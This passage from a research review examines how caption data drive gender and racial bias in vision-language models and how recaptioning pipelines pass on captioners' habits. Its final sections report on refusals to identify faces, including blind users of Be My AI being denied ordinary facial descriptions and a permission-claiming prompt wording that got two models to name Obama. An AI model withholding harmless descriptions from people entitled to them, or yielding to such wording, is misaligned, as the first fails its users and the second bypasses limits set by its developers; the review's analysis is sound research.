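where $\hat{y}_c$ is the line's prediction for word $c$ and $\bar{y}$ is the average over all words. For one CLIP model, $R^2$ was between 0.57 and 0.71, depending on which pictures of men and women the researchers used, and was highest with pictures from LAION itself. Eleven other CLIP models gave similar results. The two versions of Stable Diffusion scored 0.64 and 0.63. Girrbach and colleagues summarise this by saying that the data predict 60 to 70 percent of the models' gender bias.

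The line captures 60 to 70 percent of the variation between words. If "sailor" leans more towards men than "client" does in the data, it usually does so in the model too. Pushing every word in the model towards men by the same amount would leave $R^2$ unchanged, because the line would only shift. Balancing the data would therefore not necessarily remove 60 to 70 percent of the bias. The remaining 30 to 40 percent is also hard to interpret, because it includes errors in the labels and measurements and may include amplification and indirect associations between words. Curved lines improved the fit by only one to three percentage points.

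A more serious limit for studying captioning habits is that the measure depends on who is in the pictures as well as on how people describe them. Suppose 90 percent of the pictures captioned "nurse" show women and every caption is accurate. The data would have a strong gender bias for "nurse" even though no captioner had guessed or stereotyped. Rewriting the captions to follow a museum's guide would leave most of that bias in place.

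A correlation also can't establish which property of the data produced the bias. A CLIP model trained from scratch on LAION-400M must have learned its associations from that dataset's image-caption pairs, because it has no other source of knowledge. But the bias may come from something that correlates with the direct pairing of a word with women, such as other words that often appear near it. The evidence for Stable Diffusion is less direct, because its makers trained it on parts of LAION-5B, which the researchers assumed was similar to LAION-400M.

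Using models to label the data may also make the fit look better than it is. If a classifier tends to label hairdressers as women because of the setting, it will count too many women among the hairdressers in LAION. The vision-language model that labelled Stable Diffusion's pictures may make the same mistake, and the shared error would raise the correlation.

Comparing models trained on different collections avoids some of these problems but creates others. Ghate and colleagues compared 131 CLIP models, using Conceptual 12M as the baseline. Models trained on most of the other large collections had higher bias scores, and those trained on data filtered by a neural network scored highest. The researchers suggest that removing names from Conceptual 12M may have reduced bias, but they leave the question open.

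Their measure is another reason for caution, because its 26 tests cover race, gender and age but also compare flowers with insects and musical instruments with weapons. Each test records whether a model links one group with pleasant things more than another. A model trained on Conceptual 12M may therefore score lower partly because it has learned less about flowers.

### What earlier systems kept and dropped

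CLIP produces similarity scores and Stable Diffusion produces images, so most of the evidence about descriptions comes from older captioning systems trained on COCO. Each COCO image has five human captions, which can be compared directly with the model's.

In *How do image description systems describe people?*, Van Miltenburg (2020) collected the output of nine systems from 2016 and 2017 for the same 40,504 images. He used a grammar with 40 kinds of modifier that people apply to strangers, such as words for height, mood and hair colour, to check which kinds the systems used. Most systems used three to five kinds, and the most varied used 13. Across all nine systems, 26 kinds never appeared. Modifiers were rare, at about one for every ten mentions of a person.

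All nine systems had trained on COCO, so the captions can't explain why one used 13 kinds of modifier and another only three. Van Miltenburg suggests that the training method may explain the difference. The system with the most kinds was a generative adversarial network, in which one network writes captions and another tries to tell them from human ones, so training rewards captions that look human. Its more varied captions also reproduced more of the human describers' habits, as it was the only system to mention ethnicity and did so only for Asian people. All nine systems used words about attractiveness almost exclusively for women and children, and mentioned hair colour only for women.

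The counts are preliminary because the grammar sometimes assigns a word the wrong meaning. For example, it counted "a big crowd" as a comment on body size. The study also recorded whether a kind of modifier occurred but did not check whether it was accurate.

*Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, published the following year, compared captions from six systems with the human ones. According to its crowdsourced labels, only 226 of 15,762 COCO images had a darker-skinned woman as their main subject.

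The researchers found the same marking in COCO's human captions that van Miltenburg had found in Flickr30K. Describers mentioned race for an estimated 0.54 percent of people who appeared to be Black and 0.03 percent of those who appeared to be white, a ratio of 18 to 1. Yet five of the six systems never used a racial term. Because describers mention race so rarely, the likeliest wording seldom includes it, and in this respect the systems' captions were more even-handed than the human captions used to train them.

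*Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* points out that rarity alone doesn't account for this. "Japanese" appeared 69 times in the training captions but never in one system's output, while "soaked" appeared 61 times in the captions and six times in the output. The invented example at the start of this section suggests that a system's use of a word depends on how many describers use it for similar pictures. Most people may mention that a drenched dog is soaked, while only one in five mentions that a street is Japanese.

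The sixth system, Transformer, used a racial or cultural term in 14 captions. For 10 of these, no human caption of the same image contained such a term. For example, it described people watching a horse and carriage as "a group of indians". No human captioner had made this error about these people, but it still originated in the data, because the word must have come from captions of other images.

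The researchers also tested for less obvious differences. They covered the people in each picture and matched scenes with darker-skinned people to similar scenes with lighter-skinned people, which gave 876 images. They then trained classifiers to guess the skin tone from the caption alone. In the table, a score of 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Captions | Guess based on the sentence's overall meaning | Guess based on the 100 most common words |
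|---|---|---|
| Human | 68.9 | 61.8 |
| Six systems | 52.2 to 56.3 | 62.8 to 68.0 |

The differences in meaning nearly disappeared from the systems' captions, but the differences in word choice remained and may have grown. One system used "road" more often for pictures of darker-skinned people and "street" more often for pictures of lighter-skinned people, although the scenes looked alike. The researchers concluded that bias seems to increase as systems improve. The evidence for this is limited because they tested only six systems on 176 images. The margins of error also overlap for most of the systems, and one of the newer ones scored lower than the oldest.

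### Finding the stage where a harm begins

Comparing human and system captions can't show whether an error began with the people who wrote the human captions, the part of the system that analyses the image, or the part that writes the text. Wang and colleagues therefore examined four stages: human labels for everything in a picture, labels from the system's vision part, human captions, and the system's captions. They tested the method on VinVL, a leading captioning system at the time.

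| System captions compared with | Possible origin of a harm that this comparison reveals |
|---|---|
| Human labels | The human captions or any part of the system |
| The system's own labels | The human captions or the part that writes |
| Human captions | The system |

They first checked the system captions for words that go beyond the human labels. For COCO, 11,328 of 17,360 captions, or 65 percent, had at least one such word. Of these cases, 68 percent involved objects missing from the picture, 23 percent involved concepts that nobody can see (such as a mood or an occupation), and 9 percent involved terms more specific than the labels.

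The 65 percent is an upper bound on the share of captions that may contain a stereotype, and the true share is probably far lower. People don't label everything, so an object without a label may still be in the picture. The test also counted "street" as too specific where the label was "road". Because the comparison is with human labels, it can't show which details the system invented and which it learned from human captions. The equivalent figure for Conceptual Captions was 79 percent, but that collection has no human labels, so the researchers used the human captions as the standard instead.

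The researchers also counted captions with demeaning words.

| Collection | Human captions | System captions |
|---|---|---|
| COCO | 58 | 0 |
| Conceptual Captions | 37 | 28 |

The paper attributes both human counts to COCO, which must be a slip, since the same passage draws a conclusion about both collections. The count of 58 is almost certainly COCO's, because it comes first and has a much higher upper bound than the count of 37, as expected for a collection with five captions per image.

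The COCO comparison is also uneven, because the researchers pooled five human captions per image while the system wrote only one. With a single human caption per image, the count would have been between about 12 and 58, which is still above zero. The comparison for Conceptual Captions is fairer, because each image has one caption from each source, but the difference is small. All the counts depend on which sense of a word the software assumed, and the count of 28 system captions could be anywhere from 7 to 613.

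Wang and colleagues attribute the lower counts to the system's less varied language, which fits the disappearance of racial terms in the earlier study. More common captioning habits were more likely to carry over into the system's captions. A further test for four specific harms, such as calling Black men "boys" or women "girls", found 27 system captions for COCO with at least one, compared with 178 human captions. Calling women "girls" was the most frequent harm.

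Systems can also leave a person out of a caption. In COCO, human captions omitted darker-skinned people 0.03 percentage points more often than lighter-skinned people, while the system's captions omitted them 1.13 points more often. Neither gap was statistically significant, so the increase is not good evidence of amplification.

### Guessing gender from objects

Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025) argue in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* that a measure of amplification should indicate its direction. A system that writes "a woman is holding a knife" may have seen a knife and guessed the gender, or seen a woman and guessed the object. The first error would call for more training pictures of men with knives, and the second for more pictures of women with other objects.

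To measure how far gender influences the rest of a caption, they hide the gender words and train a classifier to guess the gender from what remains. To measure how far objects influence gender, they hide the object words instead. Each test gives a bias score, $B$, for the human captions and another for the system's, which they combine as follows:

$$D = \frac{B_{\text{system}} - B_{\text{human}}}{B_{\text{system}} + B_{\text{human}}}$$

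A positive $D$ means the system is more biased than the human captions, and a negative $D$ means it is less biased. All 13 systems tested had a negative $D$ for the influence of gender on objects. But eight had a positive $D$ for the influence of objects on gender, up to 0.27 for an early system called NIC. At that value, NIC's bias score is about 1.75 times that of the human captions.

The formula behind the result for objects multiplies the classifier's accuracy by how often the object words occur, so a system that names fewer objects can appear less biased without treating men and women more alike.

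Another experiment suggests why systems guess gender from objects. Nair and colleagues covered more and more of the person in each picture and had a system called BLIP describe the results. BLIP's score for the influence of objects on gender rose from 0.10 with the original pictures to 0.33 with the person fully covered, when it could use only the surroundings and its training.

All eight systems that amplified this bias had trained on COCO. The three systems that had not trained on it, including LLaVA, were less biased than COCO's captions in both directions. This doesn't prove that COCO was responsible, since these three also differed from most of the others in design. Their scores can't count as reduced amplification either, because the researchers compared them with captions these systems had never learned from.

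A developer can also reduce a bias without changing the captions, though perhaps with a drawback. A version of NIC trained with Equalizer, a method meant to stop models guessing gender from context, relied slightly less on objects to guess gender. But it lost most of the original's advantage in the other direction, where its score went from −0.44 to −0.09.

Newer models seem to have more similar error rates for men and women when the person is visible. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* tested six of them on COCO pictures that each show one person. Without sample captions, the error rates for men and women differed by less than two percentage points in every model. The test counted captions without a gender word as correct, so the rates may be similar partly because the models wrote "person".

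### Changing the captions

Only an experiment that changes the captions and keeps everything else the same can show that captions cause a model's habit. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* does this by adding captions to the prompt, which requires no training. When one model had to choose between "his" and "her" for people at work, adding eight samples of women turned a 27.5-point bias towards men into a 27.2-point bias towards women. The shifts in captions were smaller.

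The captions were only part of the cause. When the researchers kept the sample captions but replaced the photographs with computer-generated ones, gender bias fell in most of the models. The experiments also tested only how models respond to captions in a prompt. Training on millions of captions may affect them differently.

Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models*, came closer to a direct test by retraining models. They took existing versions of three kinds of model and trained each for one more pass through image-caption pairs. During this pass, software replaced gendered words with neutral ones in a growing share of the captions, from 15 to 100 percent, so that "A woman walking her dog" became "A person walking their dog". As a control, they trained the same starting models for an extra pass on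 the original captions, to separate the effect of the new wording from that of longer training.

After training on the neutral captions, most of the models performed more evenly across pictures of men, women and people of unstated gender when answering questions or matching images with sentences, and their overall performance hardly suffered. This is good evidence that the words in captions affect how a model treats people, but none of the tasks involved writing descriptions. Cabello and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Amend and others that used neutral words with captioning models and found this a workable way to reduce gender bias. A model that has learned to write "person" may still associate hairdressing with one gender, as Marin-Llobet and colleagues found when they made models guess.

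Later training can also override what a model learned from its first captions. Cabello and colleagues found that amplification after pretraining did not predict amplification after fine-tuning (further training for a particular task). *From Global to Local* (2025), a study of CLIP, summarises earlier experiments with conflicting results. One found that bias from pretraining had no effect on later tasks. Another found an effect in vision models, but only when the fine-tuning data were scarce or biased. In a third, on text models, the fine-tuning data mattered much more than the pretraining data.

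Researchers could directly test how captions affect a model's descriptions by training copies of the model on the same pictures, with captions that differ in a single habit. One set might mention race only for people who aren't white, another for everyone and a third for no one. After tuning all the copies in the same way, the researchers would ask each one to describe new pictures, without mentioning race in the request. Girrbach and colleagues and Nair and colleagues studied finished models instead. Few groups outside the large companies can afford to train several copies of a current model for such a comparison.

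## What changes when models write the training captions?

Recaptioning means having a vision-language model write new captions for images that already have them. Developers then train the next model on these synthetic captions, alone or mixed with the original text. Developers of image generators also recaption, and *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of image generation, calls this standard practice in the field. Developers usually recaption because web captions are short and noisy, and often describe a picture's context more than its content.

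Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) describe an early chain of two captioning models in *ShareGPT4V*. They used an image-capable version of OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe about 100,000 pictures, trained a smaller captioner on those descriptions, and used it to describe 1.2 million pictures. They told GPT-4 to describe only what it could determine confidently and to "minimize aesthetic descriptions as much as possible". For pictures of celebrities, they also gave it the person's name.

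GPT-4 followed these instructions loosely. It wrote that the stance of a child at bat in a baseball game "exudes determination and focus", and it called the spectators engrossed in the game even though it noted that their faces were too blurred to read. It left out the child's gender, writing "the player" and "their hands", but the smaller captioner, given the same picture, wrote of the intensity in "his eyes". This example shows that a student model can add a gender that its teacher leaves out, but not how often that happens.

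A longer caption can also give less information about people. Another picture shows a railway platform, and four of the five crowdworkers who captioned it for COCO mentioned children or a family. GPT-4 wrote three paragraphs, copying out the safety notices and calling everyone "people".

A year later, Li, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?*, recaptioned about 1.3 billion images, a filtered part of CommonPool. Their prompt asked for a detailed caption, "as descriptive as possible", and didn't mention people. Their captioner used greedy decoding, which can turn a majority habit into a universal one. Synthetic captions then pass the exaggerated habit on as training data. If a share $p$ of the next model's captions is original text, the habit's share in the new data is

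$$h_{\text{next}} = p\,h_{\text{human}} + (1-p)\,h_{\text{captioner}}$$

Suppose 60 percent of human captions use "grandmother" for a certain kind of person, and the captioning model always does. A model trained only on synthetic captions gets no examples of the alternative, so even sampling from its probabilities would not recover it. If 80 percent of the training captions are original text, as in the main CLIP models that Li and colleagues trained, the share using "grandmother" rises only from 60 to 68 percent.

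### One pipeline, step by step

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training*, document a more careful process at the Chinese company Tencent. It produced 100 million captions in five steps:

1. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o images with their web titles and asked for two versions of each caption. The first had to be accurate and free of subjective comments such as "gives a sense of tranquility". In the second, GPT-4o was to add names of people and places from the title if "these can be inferred from the image".
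2. People checked the results by hand and kept 43,408 captions.
3. The researchers trained Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on these captions.
4. The new captioner wrote eight captions for each of 300,000 images. A critic built from two large models split each caption into details and checked them against the image. The researchers trained the captioner to prefer the best of the eight to the worst, then repeated the step with new images.
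5. The finished captioner described the 100 million images.

The fourth step uses direct preference optimisation, whose loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the image with its instruction, $y_w$ the better caption and $y_l$ the worse one. The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen earlier copy. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls as the model makes the better caption more likely, and the worse one less likely, than the frozen copy does. Which caption counts as better depends entirely on the critic. If the critic accepts "woman" for anyone with long hair, this training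 will not discourage that guess.

The process raised the share of captions with no false detail from 48.3 to 77.9 percent on a test set, as judged by GPT-4o. But that score covers every kind of detail, from chemical formulas to furniture, with no separate figure for statements about people.

GPT-4o's instructions contained no rule on gender, race, age, occupation or family. Their one example of a subjective comment is about the atmosphere of a scene, so it is unclear whether "a worried woman" would count. If an image were titled "Ruth Amsel gives her grandson Leo a hot drink at the reopened station in Leeds", GPT-4o should leave out Ruth Amsel's name, which the picture alone doesn't reveal, and keep "Leeds" only if there is evidence such as a station sign. It may well keep "grandson", because the rule lists only kinds of names, followed by "etc.". The prompt also forbids any mention of where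 added information came from, so a detail that only the reporter knew would look like something visible in the picture.

### Descriptions spoken aloud

PixMo, a collection from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, relied on people instead. In *Molmo and PixMo*, Deitke, Clark and colleagues (2024) wanted to train open models without copying closed ones, so they asked annotators to talk about each image for at least 60 seconds, later 90. Speaking is faster than typing, and the recordings proved that nobody had pasted in text from an existing vision-language model. The first of the annotators' seven questions was what the image showed at a glance, and the others covered the objects and their number, any writing, where things were, small details, the background, and the style and colours.

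None of the questions is about people. COCO's instructions ruled out names, imagined speech and guesses about what happens next, but these questions do not. An annotator looking at the platform photograph could reasonably answer the first question with "a grandmother and her grandson". The time limit may encourage such guesses, as COCO's eight-word minimum may have encouraged filler, but that is conjecture.

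PixMo's captions, which average 196 words across 712,000 images, aren't purely human either. A language model tidied each transcript of a spoken description, or merged several into one caption, without seeing the images. It removed traces of speech and made the style more uniform. If a speaker said "maybe his daughter, I'm not sure", this editing could easily cut the doubt. The vision-language models trained on both the raw transcripts and the tidied captions, and did slightly worse with either alone.

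The model also performed strongly when Deitke and colleagues trained it on GPT-4o's captions of the same images, so human speech was not necessary for good test scores. The case for PixMo therefore depends more on its independence from closed models than on performance.

Molmo's successor relies more on earlier models. For *Molmo2*, Clark, Zhang and colleagues (2026) again had people describe what they saw, this time in video clips. The first Molmo then captioned individual frames, and a language model merged the human and machine descriptions into one text per video, averaging 924 words. A habit that Molmo picked up from PixMo's speakers can therefore return in Molmo2's training data, in sentences that are hard to trace to a person or a model.

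### More detail, more gender bias

In *From Descriptive Richness to Bias*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2024) trained copies of one model on the same photographs with different captions. This is the best evidence on how enriched captions affect the models trained on them, and it comes close to the direct test that most studies of captioning habits lack. One set of captions was COCO's, written by humans, and another was in the style of ShareGPT4V. For the other two sets, ChatGPT merged existing captions with the output of vision programs. FuseCap draws on tools such as object detectors, and CapsFusion adds a caption from the model BLIP.

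Hirota and colleagues measured each set of training captions, trained a copy of BLIP on it, and then measured the captions that copy wrote for new COCO images. In the table, the figure before each arrow is for the training captions, and the figure after it is for the trained model's captions.

| Training captions | Average length in tokens | Wrong gender | Stereotype score | Gap in objects mentioned | Captions with an absent object |
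|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 11.3 | 0 → 3.1% | 0 → 5.5 | 7.0 → 7.8 | 0 → 4.7% |
| CapsFusion | 16.9 | 1.4 → 4.2% | 1.2 → 6.3 | 7.6 → 8.8 | 3.5 → 7.2% |
| FuseCap | 39.8 | 3.2 → 4.8% | 14.3 → 17.3 | 9.9 → 16.3 | 9.2 → 13.2% |
| ShareGPT4V | 166.1 | 2.5 → 3.4% | 17.4 → 14.3 | 24.9 → 30.5 | 20.7 → 21.5% |

The stereotype score measures how much better a classifier guesses the person's gender from the rest of the caption than a classifier trained on human captions does. The gap in objects compares how often captions mention an object when it is present in pictures of men and when it is present in pictures of women. ShareGPT4V's captions, for instance, mentioned handbags much more often for men, while COCO's hardly differed. COCO has zeros because its own captions served as the standard, so the zeros don't mean that those captions were free of bias or error.

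According to the paper's summary, models trained on enriched captions amplify gender bias by an average of 30.9 percent and hallucination by 59.5 percent. The hallucination figure matches the average relative increase in the share of mentioned objects that are not in the picture. CapsFusion contributes most to that average because its share doubled from 2.2 to 4.4 percent, even though its captions are the shortest of the three enriched sets. The share also rose from 0 to 3.1 percent for the model trained on COCO, so training a model causes some of the increase even without enriched captions.

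The copy of the model trained on ShareGPT4V got gender wrong 3.4 percent of the time, barely more often than the copy trained on COCO, at 3.1 percent. It mentioned an absent object in 21.5 percent of its captions, compared with 4.7 percent for the COCO-trained copy, but its captions were fourteen times as long, which left many more chances for error. Per object mentioned, its error rate was 6.9 percent, a little over twice that of the COCO-trained copy.

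The stereotype score has a similar weakness, since longer captions give the classifier more clues, and some of those clues may be accurate descriptions of clothes. The caption sets also differ in how they were made, not only in length. Hirota and colleagues found an almost perfect positive correlation between the score and the share of a picture's objects that the captions mention, but they compared only four sets. They didn't test race.

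### Names, moods and stock phrases

Captions written from the image alone tend to lose names. Li and colleagues' captioner turned a "Western Kingbird" into "a small, gray and yellow bird", and Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier captioners for phrases like "a man performing on stage". Losing names may partly explain a drop in one of Li and colleagues' tests. A CLIP model trained on the original captions recognised 69.7 percent of images in ImageNet, a standard test of object categories, while one trained only on the new captions recognised 36.0 percent. Length or style must matter too, because a model trained on the old and new captions joined together, which included the original names, reached only 43.3 percent.

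Some newer systems put names back into captions. *Z-Image* (2025) describes a captioner that takes facts from an image's metadata so that an image generator can learn to draw named things, such as West Lake in Hangzhou. In Tencent's *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025), a separate program identifies characters, landmarks, brands and artworks, a list that doesn't include private people. A caption enters the training data only if it agrees with what the program found.

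It is less clear how much the added names help a model recognise people. Zhang and colleagues tested models trained on 20 million captions each. On pictures of celebrities, the model trained on their captions scored 27.1, the one trained on original alt text scored 22.7, and the one trained on captions written by Qwen2-VL before its special training scored 34.5. The test had 1,197 images in 20 categories, or about 60 per category, so a seven-point gap may reflect a difference of only a few pictures.

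Developers disagree about whether captions should describe moods. A prompt in *AnyCap Project* (2025) rules out "inferences about motivations or thoughts" and guesses about what happened before or after. The HunyuanImage captions have a separate field for atmosphere, which developers can include or leave out in training. In *Xray-Visual Models* (2026), the synthetic video captions were repetitive, so the developers had a language model rewrite each one "vividly" in under thirty words. This removed the repetition, but a model that works only from text seems likely to invent feelings when asked to be vivid. The evidence on moods consists of prompts like these and examples like the determined baseball player, not counts.

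*A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) counts stock phrases in up to a million captions from each of several public collections. It looks for openings such as "The image shows", and for captions whose first five words are among the 100 most common openings in the collection.

| Collection | Stock opening | One of the 100 most common openings |
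|---|---|---|
| PixelProse | 100% | 65% |
| PD12M | 99.98% | 91% |
| Danbooru-Florence (anime) | 77% | 99% |
| Li and colleagues' recaptions | 0.4% | 28% |
| Oh and colleagues' own captions | 1.3–2.3% | 4–16% |

PixelProse's result follows from its prompt, which told the captioner to begin with fixed words. These counts cover openings of every kind, so we can't tell from them whether descriptions of people have become equally uniform. A phrase like "a young woman with long dark hair" could be just as formulaic without appearing in the first column.

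### One prompt for hundreds of millions of captions

A developer can change a rule for describing people by editing a single recaptioning prompt. Oh and colleagues' prompt for photographs includes the line "Describe people by visible attributes only", and they used it for about 479 million of their 490 million captions. Generating all the captions took about 12,700 hours on one type of graphics processor. People working at the VizWiz crowdworkers' pace of 47 seconds per image would have needed about 6.4 million hours. Girrbach and colleagues also set one rule for a whole corpus, asking a model to use "plain, objective and scientific language" to caption every person they had detected in LAION-400M.

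There is good evidence that changing a prompt changes the captions. Oh and colleagues gave one captioner the same images under two prompts, their own and one used by Li and colleagues. On about 4,500 web images, captions from their prompt averaged 15.2 checkable claims in the first 64 words, compared with 11.3 for Li's. Their prompt also led to more varied openings, with 14 percent of captions starting with one of the 100 most common openings, compared with 60 percent. But the image didn't support a larger share of the claims, 3.0 percent compared with 2.2 according to one judging model and 6.6 compared with 4.5 according to another.

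It is unknown whether the line about people had any effect, because the two prompts differ in nearly every sentence and the researchers sorted claims into types such as objects, attributes and lighting, with no separate type for identity or emotion. The line also leaves the captioner to decide whether gender and race are visible attributes, while Cooper Hewitt's guide has separate rules for each.

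When a prompt leaves something unspecified, the captioning model follows its own habits, and the next model learns them. Hirota and colleagues' results support this, since the caption set with the largest gap between men and women in objects mentioned also produced the model with the largest gap. *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026) likewise reports that vision-language models inherit a teacher model's biases and failures, but its student model learns from the teacher's responses to the student's own answers rather than from finished captions. *TextTeacher* (2026) warns that bias passed from a captioner into another model's image vectors may be hard to detect, which is plausible, but the paper does not measure it.

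Replacing human captions also removes a way of noticing guesses. Readers of Flickr30K can see that "boss" was a guess because other crowdworkers described the same man differently. A collection with one synthetic caption per image has no such disagreement. Oh and colleagues' captions come with keys that link them to the source collections, so a researcher can look up any earlier text about the same picture, but that text isn't available to a model trained on the new captions alone.

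## When do models name people or assign them to groups?

Human captions follow conflicting conventions about naming people. Museum guidelines recommend naming recognisable figures, COCO's rules forbade proper names, and captions from news sites contain many names. A model trained on such a mixture should learn where each convention applies. A photo of a film star on a red carpet resembles training images whose captions included names, while a photo of a man throwing a frisbee in a park resembles images whose captions said "a man".

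Developers then train some models to refuse, a habit the describers did not have. Some models decline to identify a person, and a few have also declined to state race or age. When a model gives no name, it may be unable to recognize the face, or its developer may have trained it to withhold the name.

### How captions link a face to a name

A model can't learn what Ruth Amsel looks like from one captioned photograph, because her name appears alongside a green raincoat, a small child and a station as well as a face. A famous actor may appear in thousands of web pictures, in different clothes and places and with different people. Those pictures mostly have the face in common, so the model lowers its loss by linking the name with the face.

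*Unmasking Face Embeddings*, a 2026 paper, measures how strong such links are. *Unmasking Face Embeddings* (2026) uses photographs of 500 celebrities and a list of their names. The researchers put each name into four short texts, such as "a portrait photo of" followed by the name, and averaged the four text vectors. The model's answer is the name whose averaged vector lies closest to the vector of the photograph:

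$$\hat{n} = \arg\max_{n}\; \cos\left(a,\ \frac{b_{n,1} + b_{n,2} + b_{n,3} + b_{n,4}}{4}\right)$$

Here $a$ is the image vector and $b_{n,1}$ to $b_{n,4}$ are the vectors of the four texts for name $n$. CLIP did best, choosing the right name for 88.7 percent of the photographs, compared with 0.2 percent for random guessing. It needed only a list of names, whereas an ordinary face-recognition system needs a gallery of labelled photographs to compare a new face with. CLIP must have learned these names from its captions. However, the test was easier than naming a stranger, because the right answer was always one of the 500 famous people on the list.

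Fame also affects which people text-writing models recognise. The Decoder reported that GPT-4 recognised prominent people, such as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but not people with few pictures online.

Some models can't name even very famous people. In a pilot test for *VLMs Need Words* (2026), researchers showed InternVL3.5-14B, a model anyone can download, four photographs each of five celebrities and asked it to name them. It correctly named Barack Obama and Donald Trump every time, the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo once, and Lionel Messi and the singer J-Hope never. In nine of its eleven failures it gave a wrong name, twice calling Messi "Cristiano Ronaldo". These errors suggest that the model was unable to identify the people, since a model trained to protect privacy would have declined to name them. Training on captions that a model wrote from the image alone could cause this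 gap, because such captions tend to leave out names, but this is conjecture.

### GPT-4V and the added refusal

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) is the best early record of a developer making a model refuse to do something it could already do. In a system card, a developer reports how it tested a model for risks. GPT-4V was the version of GPT-4 that accepted images. OpenAI finished training it in 2022 and released it widely in September 2023.

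For the identification tests, OpenAI used public collections of celebrity photographs, pictures of members of the US Congress, and pictures of employees to represent private and semi-private people. It tested whether the model could find a person among several pictures, given a reference picture, and whether it could name prominent celebrities and politicians from a single image. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse such requests. In internal tests, the model refused more than 98 percent of requests to identify someone, and its accuracy was 0 percent. OpenAI writes that it "steered" the accuracy to zero, which suggests that the model could otherwise have recognized some faces.

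OpenAI wanted GPT-4V to refuse not only to name people but also to say whether two photographs showed the same person, to state someone's age or race, or to draw conclusions that a picture can't support, such as what job a woman has. For that last kind of request, OpenAI collected examples from its red teamers (outside experts who try to provoke bad behaviour) and added them to the later stages of training. Afterwards the model refused all such requests in OpenAI's tests. The company called this a conservative approach and hoped to let the model answer more questions about people in low-risk situations.

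Models learn to name faces from captions and similar text, but their habit of declining to do so comes from what developers add later. It can't come from captions, because COCO's crowdworkers had to write something about each photograph they described, and people don't publish refusals as alt text.

### Why blind testers objected

Six months before the release, OpenAI began working with Be My Eyes, whose app lets blind people ask sighted volunteers for help. Together they built Be My AI, which used GPT-4V to describe photographs from a user's phone. Nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tested it between March and early August 2023. By September, 16,000 testers were requesting an average of 25,000 descriptions a day.

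Many of the photographs showed people, and the system sometimes blurred their faces or left them out of the description. Be My Eyes told users in *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) that it shared their frustration and that OpenAI did this for privacy reasons. Testers wanted to check their own appearance and to enjoy family photographs and social media. According to OpenAI, they also wanted to know what the people they met looked like, which sighted people can see for themselves.

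Be My Eyes separated description from identification. It accepted that naming people raises difficult legal questions, and asked only for "basic facial and human descriptions". This is a strong objection to blurring, which removed the smile and the grey eyebrows along with the identity. It is weaker against the other refusals, since OpenAI listed age with race as a sensitive trait, though many people would count a woman's apparent age as part of a basic description.

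OpenAI accepted much of the argument. It said it was designing ways for the app to describe faces without naming anyone, and that it hoped one day to let blind people identify others "just like sighted people do". It left open whether blind users should get special treatment on these questions. Blind people have since used the app to ask how they look.

Neither company published how many testers wanted facial descriptions or how often the system withheld them. But the pilot shows that a refusal meant to protect the person in the picture can withhold information that nobody considers private.

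### Which models name a face now

OpenAI still trains its reasoning models to refuse to identify people, according to the system card for o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025). It does this in post-training, after the model has learned from its main corpus. Both o3 and o4-mini, as well as the earlier o1, scored a perfect 1.0 on ordinary requests to identify someone. On adversarial requests, which are designed to get round the refusal, o3 scored 0.95, o4-mini 0.88 and o1 0.77. So o1 failed on nearly a quarter of the adversarial requests despite its perfect score on the ordinary ones.

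Developers differ on whether their models should name people in photographs. In 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Small 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL all named Barack Obama when asked to name the notable people in a photograph of him. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 did so only when the instructions said that they had permission and had to begin with the words "The people in the image are". Changing the instructions can't teach a model a face, so both could already recognize him. None of the six could name a little-known man whose photograph was easy to find online.

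*MultiPriv* (2025) compares refusals on a larger scale, covering more than 50 models and nine tasks. Two of the tasks are re-identification (finding the same person again) and linking a person to private facts through a chain of reasoning. GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused often in both English and Chinese, most often on these two tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused less often, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused at most 0.34 percent of requests in any category.

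A model that rarely refuses may still recognise few people. InternVL3.5-38B almost never refused in *MultiPriv*, but a smaller model in the same family couldn't recognise Messi. Naming a president also doesn't show that a model would name a private person, since few captions link a private person's name and face.

Anthropic at first put Claude's refusal to identify people by their faces in the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before each conversation. Willison (2024), a programmer, quotes a line saying that Claude "always responds as if it is completely face blind". Because the rule was in the prompt, he wondered whether developers who use the model directly through Anthropic's API could get it to do more with faces than he had thought.

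The line is absent from Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (September 2026). Yet Anthropic's current documentation, *Vision*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, says that Claude can't be used to name people in images "and refuses to do so". Anthropic may have moved the refusal into training or into unpublished instructions. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) found that important parts of the prompt are unpublished, and the published part mentions an "image_reminder" that Anthropic can add to a conversation.

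There is less evidence about the newest models. The independent comparisons mostly cover models from 2025 and earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures how often the model responds safely to disallowed requests that combine text and images, but this score can't show how often the model would name a stranger or whether it still refuses to name a president.

### Reading a name is different from recognising a face

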